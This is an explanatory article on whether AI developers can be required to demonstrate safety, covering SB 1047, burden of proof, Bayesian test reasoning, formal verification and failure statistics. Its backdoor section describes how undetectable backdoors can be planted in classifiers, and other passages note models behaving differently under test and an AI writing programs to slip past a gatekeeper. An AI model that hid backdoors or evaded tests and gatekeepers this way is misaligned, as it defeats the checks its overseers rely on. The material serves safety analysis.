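# The "cannot prove a negative" objection to demonstrating AI safety

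## The objection and the standard of proof that laws set

The "cannot prove a negative" objection is an argument against laws that would require AI developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. It holds that safety is the absence of harm and that nobody can prove an absence, so no developer could comply. The objection usually concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Companies that sell food additives, medicines or aircraft cannot prove that their products will never hurt anyone either, but governments have required them to provide evidence of safety for decades.

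The objection was debated most publicly in California in 2024, when State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). Later versions of the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and other harms of similar severity. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, test their models against it and keep the ability to shut them down.

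Opponents described this as a demand for proof. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that developers would have to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused", even before training began. The trade group Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* complained that developers would have to imagine every bad outcome of anyone's future use of their tool, which it called an impossible task. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), critics repeatedly used the words "prove", "guarantee" and "certify", and opposing researchers at Caltech called such confidence "virtually impossible". Brookings agreed with the researchers on that point, because developers struggle to draw out everything a large language model can do, but disputed that the bill required such confidence.

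### The wording of SB 1047

The wording of the duty changed several times, and the objection fits some versions better than others. In the March 2024 text, which the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. The developer had to certify the determination under penalty of perjury.

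The critics' objection had some basis, because a positive safety determination was an absence claim, a statement that something does not exist or will not happen, about a model that nobody had trained yet. But a developer could train a model without making the determination if it had cybersecurity protections, a shutdown capability and a written protocol, and if no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Making the determination exempted the developer from those other duties. A developer that made it in good faith and turned out to be wrong still complied with the bill if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the remaining requirements.

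By June the determination had become a "limited duty exemption", which required "reasonable assurance" that the model lacked hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22 because a developer would need test results before training the model but could not test the model until it was trained. Developers could train without the exemption, but the complaint about timing was sound. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) reproduced the complaint and also found it confusing that developers should assess a model before it existed. Its amendments abolished the exemption.

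The remaining duty was to write a protocol that gave reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model with "an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". Reasonable assurance was defined only in the negative, as something that "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The duty therefore allowed some risk, as long as it was not unreasonable, and some uncertainty about how large the risk was.

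The committee reviewing the bill partly conceded the objection, because it found one duty that developers might be unable to meet. The bill made the original developer answerable for copies of a model that other people had fine-tuned, or trained further on new data, using up to nearly a third of the original computing power. OpenAI had reported that its models' behaviour began to change after 50 to 100 training examples. The committee put that at roughly 200,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, compared with a leaked figure of 13 trillion for the original training of GPT-4. It doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across so wide a range of modifications, and proposed letting a regulator revise the threshold from 2027.

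Other critics objected that the bill was vague. In July, Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, had told two Silicon Valley investors that good-faith mistakes and incorrect predictions about a model's performance would not count as perjury. One of them, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), replied that the bill gave no guidance on what reasonable assurance meant short of certainty, and that company officers would have to make judgment calls, under oath, about which risks to list. That is a fair complaint about the drafting, but a vague duty can still be possible to meet.

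Wiener's amendments of 15 August removed the penalty of perjury and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Calvin, writing on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the standard changed because models can behave in unexpected ways and developers cannot foresee every harm. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, meaning the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. It concerns how the developer behaved, whereas assurance concerns how good the evidence about a model is, and a careful developer may still release a model that does great harm. Brookings judged that the new wording was probably less rigorous but gave more legal certainty, since courts have applied it for hundreds of years. Kohler (2024) reported in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that some of the bill's supporters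 regarded the amended bill as a watered-down compromise.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that both houses passed at the end of August, listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care: how good its protocol was, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it investigated risks. The bill still barred the release of a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required each developer to send the Attorney General an assessment of the risk that its own protocol "may be insufficient" to prevent such harm, which suggests that the legislature did not expect proof of harmlessness.

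The objection persisted after the amendments. In a joint letter, NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups urged a veto, arguing that developers would have to provide "reasonable care" that their models won't create harm. This odd phrasing turns a rule about conduct back into a promise about outcomes. The groups also quoted eight members of Congress, who thought it "difficult if not impossible to certify certain outcomes" without intruding on users' rights, including their privacy. The members were concerned about the practical difficulty of monitoring customers, not a logical principle. In another letter, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) credited the amendments with more flexibility and clarity but still found substantial problems in the bill's design.

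Newsom (2024), the governor, vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it selected models by their size and cost, so smaller models that were equally dangerous might escape regulation, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not argue in his message that safety is unprovable. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

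### The argument and the word "prove"

Set out in steps, the objection looks like this:

1. A model is safe only if it will cause no harm, so safety is an absence.
2. Nobody can prove an absence.
3. Therefore nobody can meet a legal duty to demonstrate that a model is safe.

Four terms help in judging the objection. A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm, such as a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen more contagious. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence, and therefore who loses when the evidence falls short. The standard of proof determines how convincing the evidence must be. The Assembly committee's amendments of June 2024 replaced the language of hazard in SB 1047 ("hazardous capability") with the language of risk. The committee described this as a simplification, but it also changed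 what a developer would have to show, because a model with a dangerous capability is still a hazard behind strong safeguards but may pose only a small risk.

"Prove" has three meanings in this debate. A mathematician proves a statement by deducing it with certainty from stated assumptions. An engineer or scientist proves it by showing that it is true with a stated level of confidence, which always leaves some chance of error. A litigant proves it by meeting a legal standard, which in most American civil cases means showing that it is more likely true than not.

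Nobody has a deductive proof that a frontier model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. Such a proof would need assumptions that cover every input the model could receive and everything a user might do with the output. To establish a claim to a stated confidence, testers have to replace this one with a bounded claim, that the harm is rarer or smaller than a given limit, and they can then gather evidence for or against it. Under SB 1047 as passed, the legal question would have been the still narrower one of whether the developer took reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk. The Attorney General would have had to sue, and the party that sues ordinarily carries the burden of proof.

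The argument works only if "prove" means the same thing throughout. If it means "deduce with certainty", the claim that nobody can prove an absence is nearly true of frontier models, though mathematicians routinely prove that things do not exist. But SB 1047 never imposed a duty to prove safety with certainty, so the conclusion would not apply to it. In either of the other senses, the claim is false as a general rule. Courts, for example, regularly find that a defendant did not do something. Whether an AI developer can show that a risk is below some limit depends on the limit, the confidence the law requires, and whether anyone has a test good enough to find the danger if it exists. These are empirical questions, and the answers may well go against the developer.

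The claim that safety is simply an absence of harm also deserves some suspicion. It is strongest for general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list. In a comment quoted by Chamber of Progress, Dean Ball, then a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, imagined an attacker who writes his own malicious code and asks a chatbot only for a well-written email in the name of a water plant's IT director. Neither the model nor its developer could distinguish that request from a harmless one. If safety means that no use ever leads to harm, no useful writing tool or telephone is safe. The legislature's final text accordingly excluded harms that the developer's model had not caused or "materially enabled", and harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The remaining safety claim was conditional, holding only for a given use, setting, period and set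 of assumptions.

A further difficulty with using the objection against regulation is that its premise supports the opposite conclusion equally well. In a letter to Wiener, the House Science Committee Democrats argued that the bill's requirements were premature because developers lacked the standardised evaluations to confirm "with confidence" that a system could cause a critical harm. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, started from a similar lack of confidence in its open letter of March 2023, but called for a pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. It held that people should develop powerful AI systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.

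The two letters differ on who bears the burden of proof. When nobody knows whether a model is safe, it stays off the market if developers must persuade the state, but it can be released if the state must persuade a court. TechEquity, an advocacy group that the Assembly committee cited, said explicitly that developers must bear the burden of demonstrating that their tools do not create harm. The tests that the committee Democrats found missing were ones that would confirm danger, so evidence is lacking for danger as well as for safety. Someone who concludes from "nobody can prove safety" that the duty should be dropped has therefore assumed that release is the proper default, while someone who concludes that the system should not be built has assumed the reverse. Each assumption needs its own defence, based on the harm that delay would do and the harm that a catastrophe would do. Demanding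 certainty would also prove too much on either side, because for aircraft it would mean either abolishing certification or grounding them all.

### What safety laws require

American food law addresses the objection directly. The Food and Drug Administration's rule on food additives, section 170.3(i) of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines safety as a reasonable certainty among competent scientists that a substance is not harmful under the conditions of its intended use. The same paragraph acknowledges that nobody can establish with complete certainty, given present knowledge, that any substance is absolutely harmless. A company that wants approval must show that its additive meets the standard. It estimates how much of the additive people will eat, considers the cumulative effect of related substances in the diet, and applies a safety factor. Under a neighbouring rule, the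 amount permitted for people is ordinarily no more than a hundredth of the largest amount that did no harm to laboratory animals. The company therefore has to support a claim about a particular dose and use, rather than prove that the chemical can never do harm. The factor of one hundred is a convention and can be wrong for a particular substance, but it gives the company a test that it can pass or fail.

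The Supreme Court considered what "safe" means in its 1980 Benzene decision, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the permitted exposure of workers to benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of air to 1. The agency's policy was that nobody could determine a safe level for a carcinogen, so the limit should be as low as industry could feasibly achieve. The "cannot prove a negative" premise thus led the agency to a stricter rule. The Court set the rule aside. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, reasoned that a workplace can be safe without being risk-free, since people accept some risk when they drive or breathe city air. The agency had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not before it could regulate. Stevens did not require scientific certainty for that finding, and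 he allowed the agency to err on the side of caution.

Neither food law nor the plurality in the benzene ruling equates safety with zero risk, but they place the burden of proof on different parties. The food-additive rule makes the company show that its product is safe, whereas the benzene ruling made the government show that a workplace was unsafe. A legislature can choose either arrangement without requiring anyone to prove with certainty that there is no risk.

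No AI law enacted so far requires proof of harmlessness either. California's SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047, sets no level of confidence that developers must reach. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill that July, large developers would have to publish how they assess and reduce "foreseeable and material" risks of catastrophe, and could not make materially false or misleading statements about them. A developer whose release would pose a catastrophic risk would have to publish its reasons for going ahead, which makes sense only if the law permits such releases. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models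 to evaluate them, test them adversarially, and assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it too sets no level of certainty. A legislature could go further and require developers to obtain approval before releasing a model. An agency would then have to decide how much evidence is enough, which disclosure laws leave open, but approval does not in itself require proof of harmlessness, as the rules for food additives show.

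Wasil, Clymer, Krueger and colleagues (2024) proposed a fuller standard in *Affirmative safety*. They argued that developers of high-risk AI should have to present evidence that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. The evidence could concern a model's outputs, internal workings and training, as well as the company itself, such as its information security and its capacity to respond to an emergency. The burden of proof is on the developer, as it is for food additives, but the developer has to prove only a bounded claim, so the logical objection does not apply. The complaint in the committee Democrats' letter still does, because a threshold is of little use if no available test can tell whether a model exceeds it. For catastrophes the threshold would presumably be very low, and a lower threshold requires stronger evidence.

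## When logic and mathematics can prove an absence

Mathematicians routinely prove that things do not exist, so the claim that nobody can prove an absence is false in mathematics. For example, Euclid proved that there is no largest prime number. If there were one, multiplying together all the primes up to and including it and adding 1 would give a number that none of those primes divides evenly. That number would therefore have a prime factor larger than the largest prime, which is a contradiction.

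People also establish absences outside mathematics. Someone can show that a desk contains no passport by emptying every drawer, because the desk has a limited number of drawers. A patent examiner can reject a perpetual motion machine without building it, because conservation of energy rules out all such machines. The first conclusion assumes that the searcher would recognise a passport, and the second assumes that energy is always conserved, but nearly everything else that people call proved also depends on a premise.

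*You Can Prove a Negative*, by the philosopher Steven Hales (2005), argues on logical grounds that negatives can be proved. The law of non-contradiction, that no proposition is both true and not true, is a negative, and logicians can derive it without assuming anything. Proving a positive claim also proves a negative one, that the claim is not false. And "you can't prove a negative" is a negative, so a proof of it would refute it. These arguments are sound, but they show only that a claim can contain the word "not" and still be provable. They do not help a regulator determine whether a model is dangerous.

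Hales's argument about unicorns comes closer to that problem. He argued that if unicorns had existed, the fossil record would contain evidence of them, and it contains none, so unicorns never existed. The conclusion follows from the premises, but either premise could be wrong, since palaeontologists have not dug everywhere and many animals leave no fossils. Hales replied that all conclusions from experience are uncertain, whether positive or negative. "All swans are white" looked well supported until black swans turned up in Australia. People expect water rather than chocolate from the kitchen tap only because water has always come out. Someone who rejects "there is no Bigfoot" because searches are fallible should, to be consistent, also doubt that the tap will produce water.

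So being negative does not make a claim unprovable. Some negative claims may still be much harder to support than others, and claims about AI safety could be among the hardest.

### One counterexample against any number of clean tests

Tom Standage (2011), in *You can show something is definitely dangerous, but not definitely safe*, stated the objection in a form that Hales's criticism does not refute. Standage, an editor at *The Economist*, had often heard people demand that a technology be "proven to do no harm", and thought this as impossible as proving that there are no black swans. Finding a harm settles the matter, but a search that finds none may have looked in the wrong place, and all anyone can do then is look again in a different way.

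The asymmetry holds for universal claims over an open domain, meaning claims about every member of a class that nobody can list in full. One black swan refutes "no swan is black", but no finite number of white swans proves it. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no number of past observations logically guarantees the next one. Karl Popper later used the asymmetry as the basis for an account of science in which experiments can refute a theory but cannot verify it. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra applied the same point to software around 1970, noting that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none.

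"This model will never help anyone make a biological weapon" is a claim of this kind, because a single harmful answer would refute it. It is hard to prove because "never" covers an open-ended set of situations. "No swan in this zoo is black" is also a negative claim, but a visitor could check it in an afternoon. Conversely, one example would prove the claim that a model has an undiscovered dangerous flaw, but no number of clean tests would refute it.

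### What a clean test is worth

Standage supported the point with the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. As a statement about probability, this is usually wrong. The philosopher Elliott Sober examined it in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), using the principle that an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. If finding a fossil intermediate between two species would be evidence that they share an ancestor, then failing to find one must be at least slight evidence that they don't. That evidence is very weak if such animals rarely fossilised or few people have looked.

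Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Bryan Caplan quotes in *The Bayes Who Wasn't There*, explained why failing to see expected evidence counts against a hypothesis. A person's confidence before looking is a weighted average of the confidence they would have after seeing the evidence and after failing to see it. So if seeing the evidence would raise their confidence, failing to see it must lower their confidence.

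The size of the change is easy to calculate for a safety test. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that a model has a certain dangerous fault. Let *d* be the test's detection power, the probability that the test would reveal the fault if the fault were there. Assume that the test never raises a false alarm, so a model without the fault always passes. A clean result can then come about in two ways. Either the model has the fault and the test missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*), or the model does not have the fault, which has probability 1 − *p*. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a fault after a clean result is the first of these divided by their sum:

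P(fault | clean test) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

If 100 of 1,000 models have the fault, *p* is 10%. A test with 90% detection power catches 90 of the faulty models and passes the other 10, along with the 900 sound ones. Of the 910 models that pass, about 1.1% are faulty. With 30% detection power, 70 of the 970 models that pass are faulty, or 7.2%. With zero detection power, every model passes and the probability of a fault stays at 10%. All three tests produce the same clean report, but how much that report lowers the probability of a fault depends on the test's detection power.

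The formula is simpler in terms of odds, because a clean test multiplies the odds of a fault by 1 − *d*. A single test would need a detection power of about 99.9991% to reduce a 10% prior to one in a million. Several weaker tests can achieve the same if they fail independently. Two such tests with 90% detection power would reduce the 10% prior to about 0.11%, but the second adds nothing if it misses the same faults as the first.

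Both numbers in the formula are open to dispute. Nobody has a well-founded prior for a new kind of model, and people who start from different priors will reach different conclusions. They can still agree on how much a test should change their estimates if they know its detection power, which is the chance that it catches a fault that is present. Testers can estimate this by planting known faults in some models and counting how many the test finds, though natural faults may be harder to find. A model that behaves differently under test would lower the detection power without changing anything in the report. Developers who publish a clean result without estimating detection power therefore leave out the number readers most need.

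### Faults that no feasible test can find

Some faults may be almost impossible for any practical test to detect. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed this for backdoors, hidden mechanisms that let whoever holds a secret key change a model's output. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier performs well on the bank's test data, but the company can tell a customer how to alter a few bits of an application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier always approves it.

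One of their constructions works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, strings of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. In effect, the trainer adds a routine that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest and, if so, changes the classifier's answer. A tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This construction protects the backdoor only from testers who cannot look inside the model.

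A second construction withstands inspection too, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for simpler models, namely networks with a single hidden layer and classifiers trained on randomly generated features of the data (Random Fourier Features). The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. A tester who has the finished model and the training data still cannot tell, in any feasible amount of time, whether the model contains a backdoor.

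These results rest on unproven cryptographic assumptions. The signature construction assumes that nobody can forge signatures efficiently. The other two assume that there is no efficient way to solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or to find a hidden cluster in a random network. A tester with unlimited computing power could find the backdoors. The proofs also concern classifiers with a malicious trainer, so they do not show that a large language model from an honest developer contains such backdoors. They do refute the idea that enough testing, or full access to a model's weights, must eventually expose every fault.

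They also restrict what anyone can certify. Suppose a training method produces perfectly robust classifiers, meaning that no small change to an input ever changes the answer. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, there is another classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from the robust one, even though a small change to any input can alter its answer. An efficient procedure that certified the robust classifier and rejected the backdoored one would distinguish them, which the theorem rules out.

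Goldwasser and colleagues suggested defences that do not depend on detecting a backdoor. A trainer could prove cryptographically that it had run the agreed algorithm correctly, with random numbers from a trusted source. This proof takes a lot of computation, and it helps less when the customer is paying for the trainer's expertise and so cannot prescribe the algorithm. The customer could also add random noise to each input, which disrupts a backdoor if the customer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input will be. Further training is less promising, because an attacker can build the signature-based backdoor to survive it. In the formula, proof of honest training lowers *p*, the probability that the model has a backdoor in the first place, so it can justify confidence when no test of the finished model would.

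### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification avoids the problem of untested inputs by proving a statement about every possible input. An engineer writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what a program must do. A person or a machine then constructs a proof that the code satisfies the specification, and a small, trusted, separate program checks every step of the proof.

A tester can try a program that sorts lists of numbers on a thousand lists, but a proof can cover lists of every length. If the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list is never out of order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Without this second requirement, the proof would still be valid, but it would not show that the program sorts anything.

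People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, as evidence that such proofs are impossible for AI. The theorem concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have a given behavioral property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can determine for every computation whether it will finish. Consider a program that runs some computation and deletes a database if the computation finishes. The program is safe exactly when the computation never finishes, so an algorithm that could correctly judge the safety of every program could also determine whether any computation will finish.

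*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this reasoning to a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. One rule forbids programs from ever "opening the safe". The gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until the violation occurs. But no system of machine-checkable evidence, however large, can certify all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones. For example, one program looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps without a violation, but this does not prove that it is safe. For some other rules, even violations cannot always be confirmed. If a program must publish the same output whichever of two secrets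 it holds, neither compliance nor violation can always be confirmed, because an output that has stopped looks the same as one that is slow.

This theorem is a formal version of the "cannot prove a negative" objection, but it concerns methods that must cover every program. Proving that a particular program is safe may be easy, for instance if it contains no instruction that could open the safe. A gatekeeper can also refuse any program that comes without a proof. Pérez-Acle showed that the gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. It can admit or refuse the rest. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the theoretical obstacle was rare and came mainly from programs designed to exploit it. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary software, but an AI system trying to get past the gatekeeper might write such programs.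 A gatekeeper that demands proof would reject them, along with some harmless and useful programs.

Rice's theorem does not apply to a single step of a language model. The model performs a fixed number of arithmetic operations on an input of limited length, so in principle someone could try every input. In practice there are too many, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 different prompts of 1,000 tokens. The main obstacle for neural networks is therefore their size. Pérez-Acle found a similar gap between principle and practice for programs with a time limit. Every rule becomes checkable, but a checker that is always right must run some programs for essentially the whole limit.

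Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, considers formal verification one useful method among several, but called model weights "completely intractable to reason about" in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can handle. Simplifying the arithmetic does not help, because computers round numbers and a proof that ignores the rounding may not be true of the real model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) described formal verification as a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions, but also concluded that current methods cannot provide strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

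Researchers have had some success with very small networks. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark described an automated method that extracted the algorithm a network had learned for adding numbers and wrote it as Python code. The researchers then translated the code into Dafny, a language for verified programs, and proved that it adds any numbers correctly, including ones not in the training data. Tegmark called this a toy example. The proof applies to the extracted code, so anyone relying on it must either run the code in place of the network or show separately that the two always agree.

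The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, noted another difficulty besides size: verification often cannot deal with properties that depend on meaning, because these typically have no mathematical formula. For example, engineers can write a formula for "the output is in ascending order", but nobody has one for "the answer would not help a terrorist".

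### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious attempt to overcome these difficulties is a research programme that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out. They would place the burden of demonstrating safety on developers once an AI system is dangerous enough, and they argued that tests alone cannot discharge it. Their alternative has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings;
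- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

For a self-driving car, the world model would cover other road users, the weather and the car's own sensors, and the specification would include rules for avoiding collisions. The verifier can check the AI system's proposed actions before they take effect, so nobody has to understand or verify the network that proposed them. This avoids the objection about billions of parameters, at least for systems whose outputs are plans or code.

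The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. According to a formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is one in a thousand, that minimum probability is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. ε has to be estimated from experience, so a claim about the physical world still depends on induction even when the proof is flawless.

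Hatfield-Dodds objected that this moves the problem without solving it, since the developer now has to persuade everyone that the world model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues answered this type of criticism by arguing that any method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. That is a persuasive reason to write the assumptions down, but doing so does not make them any easier to verify, and the word "guaranteed" may lead people to forget them.

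Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. They established that bugs in the software would not make it fail, but proved nothing about defective transistors or the descent through the atmosphere. Dickson cited an analysis in which programming failures made up about 20% of the risk to Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that act in the physical world, similarly argues that a program that satisfies a correct specification can still act unsafely if its information about its surroundings is wrong, or if an action has a different effect from the one in the model.

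The specification of harm is the hardest part to write, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and on many facts about the world. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. A measurable substitute, such as a score from human raters, might track harm well in ordinary situations but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it.

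Dickson pressed this objection with the example of machines that make DNA to order. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, one would have to simulate the virus in a human body. In 2022 the leading effort simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The paper by Dalrymple and colleagues contains a broad proposal and a narrow one. The broad one is an AI system that could verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set bound, and Dickson's criticism of it seems right. The narrow one is synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", which a commenter on Dickson's essay cited in calling the argument a straw man. This proposal is more plausible because a machine can compare a sequence with a list without simulating anybody. But the list would not cover a dangerous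 sequence that nobody had thought to include.

The programme's main funder, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has since moved towards narrower goals. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who ran ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so the agency would stop funding specialised AI for this work and concentrate on tools that any capable model could use to write and check proofs. The leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. A firewall suits formal proof far better than a chatbot does, because its designers can state exactly which traffic it should let through. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the revised thesis for ARIA's programme, Nora Ammann added that international agreement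 to release powerful AI only through verified gatekeepers had become less likely.

### Cheap proofs and faulty specifications

For most of its history, formal verification has been too laborious for all but a few projects, but AI is removing that obstacle. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the frontier models of late 2025 "crossed a threshold" in formal proof. Language models suit the work because proofs are hard to find but easy for a machine to check. A model can propose many attempts, most of them wrong, and the checker will accept only a valid one, so nobody has to trust the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that AI coding agents could make it practical to verify much of the infrastructure that AI systems run on, though it says verification cannot eliminate every risk.

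However, a proof checker cannot determine whether the specification matches what people intended. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for ordinary software. They took 500 real problems with known correct fixes from a standard coding benchmark and built a system that wrote a specification for each fix and verified the code against it. To keep the task manageable, the system used axioms, which are statements assumed without proof, to describe the existing functions that the new code relied on. A proof could therefore be valid and the fix still wrong if an axiom misdescribed a function.

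An AI agent that had to write its own specification before fixing the problem did no better than an agent working without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. Those that failed usually covered only part of the required behaviour. For example, a specification for sorting might require only that the output be in order, which an empty list satisfies. *LiveFMBench* (2026), another test of AI-written specifications, also found that AI systems fail to produce correct ones even under the most favourable conditions.

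AI will probably get better at helping with specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues expected it to propose them, criticise them and find cases in which two candidates give different results. That should work best for software, where a bug report or a user can usually show what the program was supposed to do. For harm, an AI system could point out that two definitions give different verdicts on a particular answer, but someone would still have to decide which definition is right. Ammann similarly said that the ARIA programme funds research on how the people affected should take part in such decisions, because specifications involve choices about how much risk is acceptable.

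Ammann also observed that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must then audit carefully. But *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) warns that even experts may overlook subtle errors in a specification. The formula above applies to these audits too. If reviewers would notice only 30% of serious errors, their approval lowers the probability of such an error from 10% to 7.2%, even if every step of the proof is correct.

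## What a record without failures shows

A fault that appears in one conversation in ten is much easier to find than one that appears in one in a million, so the chance of detecting a failure depends on how rare it is as well as on how good the test is. A long record without failures can support the claim that failures are rarer than some limit, calculated from the length of the record.

### The rule of three

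Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that one use has no effect on the next. The probability that it gets through *n* uses without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 10%, a run of 100 clean uses has a probability of about 3 in 100,000, so a person who sees such a run can more or less rule out a failure rate that high. If *p* is 1%, the same run has a probability of 37% and is no surprise. By convention, statisticians draw the line at the failure rate for which a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

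(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability is about 3/*n*, an approximation known as the rule of three. The limit is about 3% after 100 trials and 0.3% after 1,000. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/*n*.

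The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the trials had a detection power of at least 95% against such a system. It is easy to misread as the probability that the true failure rate is below the limit, but that probability also depends on the prior, as with any clean test. If the only alternative is a system that never fails, a clean record lowers a 10% prior for a failure rate of 3/*n* to about 0.6%, but a 90% prior only to 31%.

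The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, that the system stays the same, and that testers notice every failure. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, gave examples where these assumptions do not hold. A program that keeps a count in a variable with a maximum value of 65,535 may work perfectly until the count passes that maximum, then fail. Another program, which mishandles 29 February, could run for 35,040 hours from March 2016 without a fault and fail the next day. They also argued that testing must start again after any change to the software, unless someone can justify keeping the old data.

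If testers notice only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. Even a complete count may mislead if it doesn't separate different kinds of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines software that decides whether to override a self-driving car's next move. The software can fail by intervening needlessly or by letting a dangerous move go ahead. The paper shows that a log that combines the two can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use it cautiously. Needless interventions are also hard to identify, because once the car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't.

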